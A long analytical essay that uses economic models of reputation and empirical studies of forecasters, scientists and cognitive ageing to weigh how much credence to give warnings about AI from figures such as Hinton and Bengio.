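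Herding could account for both silence and alarm about AI. While most of the field thought human-level machines were decades away, a young researcher who disagreed risked looking incompetent. After two Turing Award winners warned about AI, agreeing with them became safer. A junior researcher's warning in 2024 may therefore add less to Hinton's than the same warning would have added in 2015. But LeCun, who won the same prize, is less worried, so a junior researcher could also herd by agreeing with him.

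Some rewards instead move experts' forecasts further apart. In another model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, many forecasters each announce a number, and the closest to the truth wins a prize, which is split if there is a tie. An honest forecast is the most likely to be right, but a forecaster who stays near the general expectation would have to share any prize with many others. Forecasters therefore exaggerate what their private information suggests.

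Publicity is more like this contest than like a job market, since reporters have little use for another expert who holds the usual opinion. So critics who accuse the same scientist of following fashion and of seeking attention are describing opposite pressures, because fear for his career should draw his statements towards the consensus and a desire for attention should push them away from it.

### Why the young exaggerate and the established under-react

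*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a single expert over time. In Valsecchi's account, a manager invests in the same project every year. The project's true quality never changes, but she cannot see it. Each year she privately receives a new estimate, equal to the true quality plus a random error. Able managers have smaller errors than mediocre ones, and she knows which kind she is. Outsiders see only how much she invests. She wants good returns, and she wants outsiders to believe at the end of each year that she is able.

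Suppose, for example, that everyone starts out expecting a quality of 0, with a variance of 1, and that the errors in a manager's estimates have a variance of 0.25 if she is able and 4 if she is mediocre. If the first estimate is 2, an able manager should move her opinion to 1.6, while a mediocre one, whose information is less reliable, should move hers only to 0.4. Outsiders therefore treat a large first move as a sign of talent, which gives each manager a reason to move further than her evidence justifies.

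By the tenth year, the able manager already has nine good estimates, so the tenth typically moves her honest opinion by only about 0.05. The mediocre manager's earlier estimates were less accurate, so her honest opinion typically moves by about 0.15. Outsiders therefore now treat a large change as a sign that a manager's earlier information was poor, and each manager makes smaller changes than she should. This result depends on new observations adding sufficiently less information as they accumulate.

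Prendergast and Stole stress that their results come entirely from what people learn about the manager's competence, not from a pay scheme that rewards or punishes risk. They also relate the results to psychological research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one's past choices. A manager who knows she was wrong may behave the same way as one who cannot admit it to herself.

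An established expert who reverses her position has overcome this pressure. If the model describes her, her private opinion has probably changed at least as much as her public one, and listeners should take seriously the evidence that changed her mind. They should also think somewhat less of her earlier judgment, because large late changes are more common among people whose earlier information was poor. A listener can think less of Hinton's forecasts from before 2023 and still take his reversal as evidence that something important had happened. Critics of a reversal tend to draw only the conclusion about earlier judgment.

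The "old-timers" of the title are people with a long history of commitments on one question, whatever their age. A scientist of 75 who takes up a new question is a youngster because he has no earlier position on it to defend. Hinton was an old-timer on how soon machines would surpass people, since he had publicly given long timescales for years. Shortening them meant admitting a large error, so under the model that part of his reversal is somewhat credible. He had said much less about whether such machines would take control, so under the model there is reason to suspect exaggeration on that question.

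### When changing one's mind looks competent

In Prendergast and Stole's model, a manager always damages her reputation when she admits a mistake. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, showed that the damage depends on how people learn. In Li's model, a consultant reports twice on whether a project will be profitable, with more accurate information the second time, and everyone later finds out whether it was. Able consultants start with better information than mediocre ones, but the damage from changing a report depends on which group's information improves faster.

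If the able consultant's information improves faster than the mediocre one's, he trusts the new information when it contradicts his first report, and he says he has changed his mind. The mediocre consultant has less confidence in his new information and sometimes repeats his first report anyway. This is a gamble, because he will earn the most if both reports prove right and the least if both prove wrong. The gamble is especially tempting where mistakes do great harm and clients pay far more for someone they believe to be excellent. In those cases, until the truth comes out, a consultant who has changed his mind is more likely to be able than one who has been consistent. Li gives wars and major economic reforms as examples of such decisions.

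Clients view consistency more favorably when their decisions depend less on accuracy. If the mediocre consultant's information improves faster than the able one's, both consultants repeat their first reports, so the second report is useless.

How Li's result applies to AI depends on who learned most from ChatGPT and the systems that followed it, which gave everyone better evidence about language models than anyone had in 2015. Leading researchers may have learned the most, because they knew which of the new abilities were surprising and which were tricks. If so, a reversal would count in their favor. But anyone could type a question into ChatGPT, and people who had known very little may have learned the most. In that case a reversal would not distinguish able experts from mediocre ones.

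Colleagues can make experts less willing to revise their forecasts. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov 2026, first released in 2025) starts from Li's result and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster gives an opinion, receives new evidence and gives a second opinion, and her later wage depends on how able she seems. When the new evidence contradicts her first opinion, she may gain a reputation for sound judgment by keeping that opinion, particularly if she expects it to prove right. Learning that a colleague agreed with her strengthens this incentive, and she may leave the new evidence out of her report.

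Lukyanov worked out what an organizer should tell the expert about the colleague. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to reveal some agreements and never reveal a disagreement during revision. The expert then takes silence as a sign that the colleague may have disagreed, which makes her more willing to revise. The gain over telling her everything is small, about three more correct decisions per thousand in one example. If overlooking a problem is nine times as bad as a false alarm, telling her nothing about the colleague can be better.

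Bengio and most of his colleagues were in a similar position when they expected human-level AI to be far off. Each could take comfort in the others' agreement and pay less attention to signs of faster progress. But they may have agreed simply because the evidence they shared supported that view, so the similarity doesn't show that reputation kept anyone from revising their forecast.

### Whether fame makes experts cautious

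Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, modelled an adviser who recommends either a safe course or a risky one. Clients always follow safe advice, and they follow risky advice more often if the adviser is eminent. Others can see a success or failure only when clients follow risky advice. The adviser recommends the risky course if its probability of success is above L/(G + L), where G is how much she values the reputation she gains from a visible success and L is how much she values the reputation she loses from a visible failure.

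An adviser who stands to gain and lose equal amounts will recommend a risk only if its probability of success is above 50%. In an invented example, a famous adviser would gain only 0.2 from a success, because everyone already admires her, and would lose 0.8 from a failure, so she needs a probability above 80%. Such advisers recommend risks less often than juniors, but they are right more often when they do. A bonus of 1 unit for success would lower the famous adviser's threshold from 80% to 40%.

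The result requires failure to become more damaging, relative to the benefit of success, as reputation rises. Lukyanov and Vlasova give counterexamples in which this condition fails and fame makes advisers bolder. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* also predicts the opposite, that career concerns drive an agent to take too much risk. The agent in this model knows her own ability, and under a condition on how much more often able people succeed, choosing the risky project improves her reputation even if the project fails.

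A warning about AI is risky advice if people will be able to check it. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was risky in this sense, and critics still bring up its failure. A warning of extinction is less risky to give, because events can hardly prove it wrong. Fear of looking foolish should therefore discourage short-term, dated forecasts by a famous scientist much more than long-term, open-ended ones. So if Lukyanov and Vlasova are right about fame and caution, listeners should give the extra credit mainly to a famous scientist's checkable claims.

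### The assumptions behind the disagreements

Economists reach opposite conclusions about how changing one's mind affects reputation because they assume different things about the evidence. In Prendergast and Stole's model, a manager receives information of the same quality every year, so a late change reflects badly on her earlier information. In Li's model, a consultant receives better information the second time, so he can admit an early mistake without seeming incompetent. Researchers judging language models before and after 2022 were probably closer to Li's consultant.

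Economists also disagree about how firmly an audience holds its opinion of a famous expert. In Holmstrom's basic model, one more result hardly changes the audience's opinion of someone with a long record. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that a visible failure hurts an eminent adviser more than a success helps her. Hinton's experience supports both views a little. Critics kept bringing up his radiology forecast, but it didn't stop him from winning a Nobel Prize or attracting a large audience.

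The predictions also depend on whether experts know how good they are. In Holmstrom's model and in Scharfstein and Stein's, they don't, so they can't use a bold move to signal private knowledge of their ability. In Prendergast and Stole's model and in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, they do know, and a bold move can signal that ability to the audience. After decades of results, Hinton has good reason to know how well he judges neural networks, but he has had almost no results from which to learn how well he judges catastrophes.

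### What changes near retirement

Someone about to retire has few future jobs to win through a good reputation. According to *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022), the economists Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy concluded in 1992 that employers should therefore use the strongest pay incentives for workers close to retirement, because those workers have the weakest career concerns.

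Hinton's defenders can use the premise, since weak career concerns leave a scientist free to say what he thinks. But if worry about reputation had been keeping people careful, something else has to keep them careful once that worry is gone. An employer can use a bonus for this, but nobody pays a retired professor according to the accuracy of his warnings.

Davies makes a better case for the older expert. In his model, an adviser can give simple advice, such as "take the treatment", or conditional advice, such as "take it if you develop these symptoms". A condition improves the advice only if the adviser is competent, and neither the adviser nor the client knows whether he is competent. With one set of values Davies uses, simple advice is right 50% of the time. Conditional advice is right 90% of the time from a competent adviser and 50% from an incompetent one.

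Conditional advice also helps the client judge the adviser's competence. If the client initially thinks the adviser is 50% likely to be competent, correct conditional advice raises this to 64% and incorrect conditional advice lowers it to 17%. Simple advice leaves it at 50% whatever happens. An adviser who would lose valuable future work if the client thought less of him can protect himself by leaving out the condition.

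An adviser with no future work to lose can give conditional advice. Davies therefore argues that a client may prefer an older adviser to a younger one who is more likely to be competent. Suppose the younger adviser has a 70% chance of being competent but protects himself by giving simple advice, which is right 50% of the time. The client does better with an older adviser who has only a 40% chance of being competent but gives conditional advice, because that advice is right 66% of the time.

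The argument attributes the older adviser's advantage entirely to having nothing to lose, and doesn't assume that age brings wisdom. A younger adviser who could not lose his post would do even better, giving conditional advice that was right 78% of the time. Davies notes that other economists have made a similar case for tenure, the permanent appointment that protects many professors. On this reasoning, a tenured professor of 59 such as Bengio can be nearly as candid as a retired one, though this may change once he has an organisation to fund.

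The argument also relies on incompetent advice being useless rather than harmful. In Davies's model, the worst condition an adviser can give does no better or worse than a coin toss. If an expert whose judgment has declined gives confident but misleading conditions, the client would be better off with the cautious younger adviser.

### An invented example of the price of speaking

Suppose an expert who speaks out loses one unit for each year left in her career and gains 20 units multiplied by the probability she assigns to the danger. She speaks if the gain is greater than the loss. With 15 years left, she speaks only if she puts the probability above 15/20, or 75%. With two years left, the threshold is 10%. Once she has fully retired, she loses nothing by speaking, so she warns about any danger she thinks possible at all.

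A listener who hears only that the expert has warned, without her reasons or a number, learns that her probability is above her threshold for warning. How informative this is depends on what experts in general believe. The table compares a field where experts' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% with one where they are spread evenly from 0 to 20%.

| Career left (all numbers invented) | Speaks above | Average belief, 0–100% field: if she warns | Average belief, 0–100% field: if she is silent | Average belief, 0–20% field: if she warns | Average belief, 0–20% field: if she is silent |
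|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 75% | 87.5% | 37.5% | She never warns | 10% |
| 2 years | 10% | 55% | 5% | 15% | 5% |

In the more worried field, the average expert puts the danger at 50%. A warning from an expert near retirement raises the listener's estimate of that expert's belief only to 55%, while a warning from a mid-career expert raises it to 87.5%, because mid-career experts have so much to lose by speaking that only the most worried do. In the less worried field, mid-career experts stay silent whatever they think, so their silence gives the listener no information about whether AI is safe.

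Silence is much more informative from an expert near retirement than from one with more to lose by speaking. An expert who could warn at little risk and doesn't is probably not very worried. A listener who gives a retired scientist's unsupported warning less weight because it carried little risk should also give more weight to the silence of retired scientists who know the same systems. This is hard to do from news reports, which rarely cover experts who have said nothing.

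The discount disappears if the expert truthfully states her probability, because the listener no longer has to infer it from her decision to speak. Hinton has given a figure of 10 to 20 percent. In this example, an expert who had always held that view would have kept quiet until two to four years before retirement. A warning that comes at the end of a career therefore doesn't by itself prove a change of mind, since the expert also has less to lose by speaking. Hinton says he changed his mind shortly before he left Google, so the timing fits both explanations.

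The example assumes that a warning harms a researcher's career. But if her funders worry about AI, a warning may bring in money, and a public reassurance would hurt her career instead. A listener would then learn more from her reassurance than from her warning.

### Motives that the models leave out

Experts can still get public attention after they retire. If the expert in the example also gets 2 units of pleasure from publicity, whether or not she believes the warning, her threshold falls from 75% to 65% with 15 years left and from 10% to zero with two years left. At zero, a warning alone no longer shows that she is worried. The same fondness for publicity damages the older expert's credibility more because she already had little reason to hold back. On this point, critics who mention Hinton's many interviews have a better argument than those who mention only his age.

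Concern for legacy can raise the threshold for speaking, which a desire for attention lowers. Suppose a warning reduces an expert's payoff by 5 units at any age because it makes her life's work look like a mistake. With two years left and no taste for publicity, she now speaks only above 35%, so her warning indicates considerably more worry. Hinton's defenders make this argument about him, but it holds only if the warning really harms his legacy. A scientist might prefer to be remembered as the inventor who saw the danger in his own invention, in which case concern for legacy would lower the threshold, as attention does.

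Duty differs from both because it grows with the danger. If duty doubles the value of speaking from 20 units to 40, the thresholds fall by half, to 37.5% with 15 years left and 5% with two. Dutiful experts speak when they are less worried, so each bare warning indicates less worry than before. But duty, unlike publicity, gives an expert no reason to warn about a danger she doesn't believe in.

Guilt may work like duty in a scientist who already believes that she helped to create a danger. It may also stop other scientists from reaching that belief. Bengio's remark about researchers' reluctance to dwell on such dangers fits the second effect, as does Prendergast and Stole's comparison with cognitive dissonance. A retired scientist no longer has to worry about what an employer will think, but she may still find it painful to decide that her life's work was dangerous.

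## Track records of forecasters and scientists by age and fame

Models of reputation make conflicting predictions about whether established experts will be bolder or more timid than beginners. Economists have tested these models mainly on professional forecasters, who publish numbers that can be compared with what happened. No such record exists for warnings of catastrophe, so how much these studies help in judging Hinton depends on how closely his task resembles the forecasters'.

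### Economists who grew bolder with the years

The American economist Owen Lamont produced the result that best supports critics of older forecasters. His *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) used the predictions of the next year's national product, unemployment and consumer prices that *Business Week* printed at the end of each year. *The Numbers Game* (1996), in University of Chicago Magazine, describes an early version of the work and gives the sample as 118 economists and 15 computer models of the economy between 1971 and 1992.

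Lamont measured how far each forecast was from the average of all the others. If the rest of the panel expects growth of 2.5%, forecasts of 1.5% and 3.5% are equally radical. He then tested whether this distance grew with the number of years a forecaster had spent in the survey. Researchers in this field often call that number "age", so a 60-year-old who joined last year counts as young.

Forecasts of economic growth strayed from the consensus by an extra 0.22 percentage points for every ten years of a forecaster's experience. After two decades, a forecaster would be nearly half a point further from the consensus than when he started, at a time when growth was often only 2 or 3 percent. Radical forecasts were generally less accurate, and Lamont concluded that accuracy became significantly worse as forecasters grew older and more established.

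Most of the change, however, came from eleven forecasters who founded consulting firms under their own names during the period, and whose forecasts became much more radical. Those who stayed with one employer changed little. Mitchell and Pearce (2004) report in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* that the decline in accuracy disappeared once Lamont took the self-employed into account. Lamont's explanation was that firm owners want publicity more than employees do, and that striking forecasts bring it. He also thought that good predictions help a reputation more than bad ones hurt it, the opposite of what Lukyanov and Vlasova assume about eminent advisers.

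So even in Lamont's data, age was largely a proxy for an incentive to attract attention. His forecasters were predicting familiar quantities and learned within a year or so how wrong they had been. A warning of human extinction can't be checked that way, so the size of Lamont's effect can't be applied to it. But the motive he describes could well be stronger when nobody will check the forecast.

### Whether printing the forecaster's name explains the effect

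Tom Stark, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, repeated the test on the bank's own Survey of Professional Forecasters and reported results that contradict Lamont's (Stark 1997, *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*). In the abstract, he writes that "a methodological difference in the two surveys" leads to a theory that fits both sets of results, but he doesn't name the difference there.

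Anonymity is the obvious possible explanation. *Business Week*'s forecasters spoke under their own names, while the Philadelphia bank identifies its forecasters only by code numbers. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) refers to Stark's paper when discussing this feature of the survey. Established forecasters may play to an audience, in which case the effect would disappear when the audience cannot tell who is speaking.

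The evidence from other surveys is less clear-cut. Mitchell and Pearce studied a panel of economists whose names and employers the *Wall Street Journal* printed beside their forecasts. The panel grew from 12 members in January 1982 to 55 in July 2002, and it predicted two interest rates and the dollar-yen exchange rate six months ahead. Economists with ten years in the survey made interest-rate forecasts about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average than newcomers did, which suggests that appearing under their own names is not enough to make experienced forecasters radical. The newspaper did not drop people for poor results, although some who made extreme and mistaken forecasts may have left to avoid bad publicity.

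The Philadelphia survey is also an imperfect test of what forecasters say in private. Marinovic and colleagues report that forecasters often seem to send it the same numbers they prepared for the public. Preparing a second set would be a nuisance, and the survey's editor might notice the discrepancy. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in a comparable named one. Forecasters may be exaggerating in the anonymous survey too, or they may be candid, since one purpose of anonymity is to let economists take extreme positions they believe in without pressure to conform.

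Owning a firm has a more consistent effect. In the *Wall Street Journal* panel, forecasters whose firms bore their own names made interest-rate predictions that were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than those of other forecasters. Mitchell and Pearce also review two other studies. Laster and colleagues found that forecasters from independent firms made more extreme predictions of economic growth, and Pons-Novell found differences between industries, but no effect of age, in a survey of unemployment forecasts.

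| Survey and researcher | Forecasters' names | More radical with years in the survey? | More radical if independent or the owner of a firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Business Week*, Lamont | Printed | Yes, by 0.22 points a decade for growth | Yes, especially the 11 founders |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, Stark | Withheld | Contradicts Lamont | No result in the abstract |
| *Wall Street Journal*, Mitchell and Pearce | Printed | No, slightly less radical | Yes, if the firm bears the forecaster's name |
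| Livingston survey, Pons-Novell | Missing from the data | No | Differences by industry |
| Blue Chip survey, Laster and colleagues | Missing from the data | Not testable | Yes |

Anonymity may explain part of the disagreement between Stark and Lamont, but not all of it, because a survey that prints names also shows no age effect. Publicity that forecasters can profit from explains the pattern better than age does. A salaried bank economist gains less from being named in the newspaper than a consultant looking for clients.

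By this standard, a retired professor without a firm is more like Lamont's salaried economists than his eleven founders, although he may benefit from interviews in other ways. Anyone whose company or institute depends on a particular view of AI, alarming or reassuring, is more like the founders. A better test would compare the same person's anonymous and public forecasts, as Marinovic and colleagues propose.

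### Why young analysts stay near the consensus

In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock-market analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts of company earnings. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones that differed from those of other analysts, even after the economists controlled for accuracy.

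Hong and colleagues found that beginners stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to issue timely forecasts, and revised their forecasts more often. This fits the idea that career concerns weigh most heavily at the start of a career, but it doesn't fit Prendergast and Stole's picture of impetuous youngsters. It is also the best evidence here for the claim by Hinton's defenders that junior people may keep unpopular opinions to themselves because stating them is dangerous.

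Bold forecasts have been more accurate than consensus forecasts in some fields and less accurate in others. Marinovic and colleagues cite research by Clement and Tse, who found that analysts became bolder with experience and with a good record, and that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd. Lamont had found that bold forecasts by economists were less accurate. One plausible explanation is that an analyst who leaves the consensus has often learned something about a particular company, whereas few people have private information about a whole economy. Of the 33 *Wall Street Journal* forecasters whom Mitchell and Pearce examined most closely, none predicted bond yields or the yen better than assuming no change. When nobody can predict an outcome, a forecaster who moves away from the average mostly adds error. Hinton's bold claims are more like the analysts'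 forecasts when they concern how networks learn, and more like the economists' when they concern how governments and companies will behave.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann, cited by Marinovic and colleagues, found that professional forecasters who made larger changes to their forecasts also made larger errors. This also favours the critics, because Hinton's change of timescale was very large. But economic forecasters revise the same few numbers over and over, usually after minor news, so one who makes big changes is probably overreacting. Whether Hinton overreacted depends on how much was new in the language models of 2022 and 2023, which the finding about forecasters doesn't help us judge.

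Even the result on dismissals may not apply to AI researchers. Brokerage firms can compare an earnings forecast with the published earnings within months. Nobody can check a young researcher's fear of losing control of AI that way, so if voicing it hurts her career at all, it does so in some quite different way.

### Experts whom the media like

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, a total of 82,361 probability estimates according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). The experts forecast badly, and their years of experience and area of specialty made no difference. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) reports that experts who were more in demand made bolder and less accurate predictions.

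This evidence suggests that long experience is no reason to trust or distrust a forecaster, but that constant television appearances are a reason for caution. This kind of fame differs from scientific eminence because it comes from journalists rather than other specialists. Hinton has both, and Tetlock's result is a reason to discount his warnings because of his interviews, but not because of his prizes.

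How large that discount should be depends on whether media attention makes people overconfident or producers invite people who are already bold. If producers are selecting bold people, the attention doesn't worsen their judgment, and the main danger is that the public hears an unrepresentative group. If attention causes overconfidence, a scientist's statements after a hundred interviews deserve less trust than those in his first. Hinton gave the main reasons for his warning in the spring of 2023, so a listener worried about the effects of attention can judge those early statements.

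Tetlock's experts were no better at reassurance. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15 percent of the time, and more than a quarter of their sure things failed to occur. That is a reason to doubt Huang's 0 percent. Tetlock did not ask his experts about human extinction, so the 15 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. But experts evidently use both ends of the probability scale too freely, and they seem unlikely to do better with an unprecedented event.

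### Forecasters who called the big one

Warning about AI means predicting an extreme outcome, and Hinton's admirers point out that he has correctly predicted one before. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. They used the *Wall Street Journal* survey from July 2002 to July 2005, with roughly 50 economists in each round. As Keohane explains, they counted a forecast as extreme if it was 20 percent above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

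*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), an interview in *Harvard Business Review*, reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events, six of them, had the least accurate forecasts overall. They missed by 41.5 percent on average, against 17.4 percent for the other experts. Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, a banker who learned on a visit to a California jeans manufacturer that it could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Sohn decided that people must have money to spend and predicted high inflation when most economists expected it to be low. He was right and came top of the survey, after finishing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rounds.

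To see how this happens, suppose that 90 careful forecasters and 10 wild ones take part in 100 rounds. Each careful forecaster makes two extreme calls and gets one right, while each wild one makes 50 and gets ten right. The wild forecasters then produce 100 of the 190 correct extreme calls, although they are only a tenth of the panel. Anyone who ranks the forecasters by their famous successes will put the wild ones at the top and overlook the 40 failures each of them has had.

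In the same example, a careful forecaster's extreme predictions are right half the time, and a wild forecaster's only a fifth of the time. So when someone has foreseen a surprising event, it is useful to know how many other surprising events they predicted that never happened.

Daily Speculations, an investment blog, objected that three years of data is very little. That is a fair criticism of the data on economists, but Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments with similar results. A more important limit is that they define ability as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts. Someone who understands one subject deeply and guesses about everything else would score badly but still deserve attention on that subject.

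Disasters make the problem worse because people usually look up old forecasts only after one has happened. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), if forecasts are evaluated only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how a forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate, since nobody examines his forecasts while things stay calm, and people will think him wise if the disaster comes.

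The temptation to predict disaster for the credit hardly applies to warnings that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to give the credit. It does apply to warnings of smaller disasters. If an AI system caused a great many deaths, everyone who had ever sounded worried would seem wise, including people who had bad reasons. Track records guard against this if they also cover years without a disaster and include the speaker's predictions about ordinary matters.

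### Whether Hinton's bet on neural networks was luck

Fang thinks her result covers cases like Hinton's long bet on neural networks. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports that she warned against blindly following someone who foresaw a wildly successful new technology. Her warning has some merit, because plenty of researchers in the 1970s must have devoted themselves to unfashionable methods, and the public remembers the ones whose methods worked. Hinton would have seemed just as stubborn when he asked for another six months if neural networks had been a dead end.

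But unlike Sohn, who could do nothing to raise inflation, Hinton spent fifty years helping to make his prediction come true. Denrell himself distinguishes tasks that require well-defined skills, such as running a race, from tasks like trading stocks, where luck plays a large part. Research lies somewhere between the two. Hinton was lucky that computers became fast enough within his working life, but he also needed unusual skill to use them as he did.

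He also made a single prediction about neural networks and stuck to it for decades, unlike the wild forecasters in the example, who made extreme predictions in every direction. His forecast about radiologists was also bold, but it failed. His list of bold forecasts is too short to calculate an average like Denrell and Fang's.

His success is therefore good evidence that he understands what neural networks can learn, and some evidence on how far they can go. It is much weaker evidence about dates or about whether machines will try to take control, and LeCun can claim much the same success.

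### Whether old scientists resist new ideas

The German physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People often shorten this view, known as Planck's principle, to "science advances one funeral at a time." If he was right, age harms scientific judgment, at least when the evidence is new.

*Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) tested whether younger scientists accepted evolution more readily than older ones after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, describes research that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted the theory. It also mentions a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the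 continents ride on moving plates, earlier than younger ones. Established geologists perhaps risked less by backing a controversial theory, just as experienced analysts risk less by making a bold forecast.

Planck's principle is hard to use against Hinton, even if it is true. It predicts that old scientists will keep their long-held beliefs, and Hinton changed his. If age makes people rigid, critics should be more suspicious of senior researchers who looked at the same systems and kept their old opinion that the danger is remote. The evidence on how scientists responded to Darwin's theory and continental drift gives little support to that suspicion either.

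Historians know that Darwin was right, so they can treat early acceptance of his theory as a sign of good judgment, but nobody can yet say which side of the AI debate is being stubborn. Darwin's contemporaries were also judging an explanation of past events and could examine fossils and living species, whereas a warning about AI concerns machines that nobody has built.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's remark by studying what happened in parts of the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died prematurely. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field. Outsiders published more, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate number of papers that became highly cited. These outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of the field while he or she was alive.

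Because these scientists died early, the result has more to do with status than with old age. It also isn't evidence against the stars' own judgment, since a scientist who is right about everything can still scare off competitors. But if people avoid a field because they would have to contradict its most famous member, those who remain are partly people who didn't mind agreeing with him, so their consensus is weaker evidence that he is right. The same caution applies to agreement among junior AI researchers, whichever of the field's famous figures they agree with.

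### Whether scientists become less original

A 2026 *Science* article by Cui, Wu and Evans argues that "scientific disruption" declines with academic age, the length of a scientist's career, and connects the decline with the lack of mandatory retirement for older academics. This summary of the article comes from *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026).

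Researchers measure a paper's disruption by sorting later papers into three groups: those that cite it but none of the works in its reference list, those that cite it along with some of those works, and those that cite only the older works. The usual index subtracts the size of the second group from that of the first and divides by the total of all three. If the groups contain 60, 20 and 20 papers, the score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that the paper displaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it built on that work.

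*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined an earlier version of the finding with several other citation-based measures. Most of them also fell as academic age rose, so the pattern does not depend on one formula. The measures related to disruption fell most.

Larrègue and Gingras don't think the formulas measure innovation at all. They object that citing is a complicated social practice, and they dispute both the claimed relationship with age across countries and the link to retirement policy. The index can also mislead because a paper with a short reference list gives later authors fewer older works to cite alongside it, so it tends to score higher regardless of its content. Anything that shortens beginners' reference lists could therefore be mistaken for youthful originality.

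More direct evidence of how scientists respond to surprises comes from libraries that adopted new cataloguing rules, which moved some journals and led researchers to publications they had not been looking for. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) reports that younger scientists were more likely than older ones to cite the moved journals and journals unfamiliar to them, and that they went on to publish more work that unsettled existing ideas. The paper suggests that young scientists have more attention for new information because they have fewer established partnerships to keep up, an explanation that doesn't depend on mental decline in older scientists.

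If commitments are the problem, changing subjects might help. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) suggests that people who repeatedly enter new fields may be less anchored to the literature they trained on, because each move makes them newcomers again. Not all measures favour the young, either. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites Wray's finding that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries.

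All these studies concern what scientists produce rather than how well they judge ideas, and a researcher who no longer has new ideas may still be good at recognizing the importance of someone else's. The result about libraries is closest to Hinton's situation because it concerns noticing something unexpected. If older scientists tend to miss the unexpected, their typical error would be failing to react to ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio both reacted, though that doesn't show whether they drew the right conclusion.

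### What mathematicians do after the Fields Medal

The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied how status affects people who are still fairly young. The Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, goes only to mathematicians under about 40. In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), Borjas and Doran compared the winners with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the winners published less and spent more of their time on unfamiliar subjects.

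Age cannot explain the difference, because the losers were growing older too. Winning a major prize seems to make people feel freer to stray from their field, which supports part of Cantrill's complaint about Hinton. Someone with nothing left to prove in his own field may find it more interesting to talk about another one.

A medallist who moves into a new field may still be right about it, though. A mathematician who takes up biology has to learn it before he can publish, so his output would fall even if he did it well. Borjas and Doran counted papers and tracked their subjects, but they did not check whether medallists made more mistakes in the new fields than the people already working there. Someone hearing a laureate warn of a catastrophe would need to know that.

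Hinton began his public warnings about 17 months before he won the Nobel Prize, so that prize cannot be why he took up a new subject, although it surely enlarged his audience. He had already shared the Turing Award, however, and a critic who wants to apply the Fields Medal result to him should base the argument on that earlier award.

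## Experiments on older reasoners and on the audiences of experts

Scientists' careers are a poor guide to the effects of age, because people become famous, change jobs and take up new subjects as they grow older. Psychologists avoid some of this difficulty by giving the same tasks to adults of different ages. Other researchers have changed only the name on a paper, or a few sentences of a speech, and measured how the audience reacted. Their experiments can show whether audiences already give some experts too much credit, but not whether an expert is right.

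### Which abilities decline with age

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) from crystallized intelligence (the words, facts and know-how a person has accumulated). Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine studied both in *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (2015), using published norms for standard IQ and memory tests and results from 48,537 people who took tests online.

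Different abilities peaked at very different ages. According to Harvard Gazette's *Smarter by the minute, sort of* (2015), mental processing speed peaked in the late teens and early twenties, then fell fairly quickly. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, peaked around 30 and declined slowly. People were best at reading others' emotions in their forties, and vocabulary kept improving until 65 or 70. Mathematics, general knowledge and verbal comprehension also peaked late, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

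Comparisons between people of different ages can confuse the effects of ageing with those of changes in schooling, but studies that follow the same people for years give broadly similar results. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak of executive function (planning and the control of attention) at 22, memory for events at 28 and working memory at 34. All three fall steeply after about 75.

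Critics who say that mental decline begins well before 75 are therefore right about speed and some kinds of memory. But by that standard almost every senior figure in the AI debate is past his peak, including LeCun and Huang, who are both in their sixties. People also don't have to judge the dangers of AI quickly. Bengio, for example, took a winter and much of a spring to change his mind. A weaker working memory could be a bigger handicap, because a long argument has many steps to keep track of, though a scientist can write them down and ask colleagues to check them.

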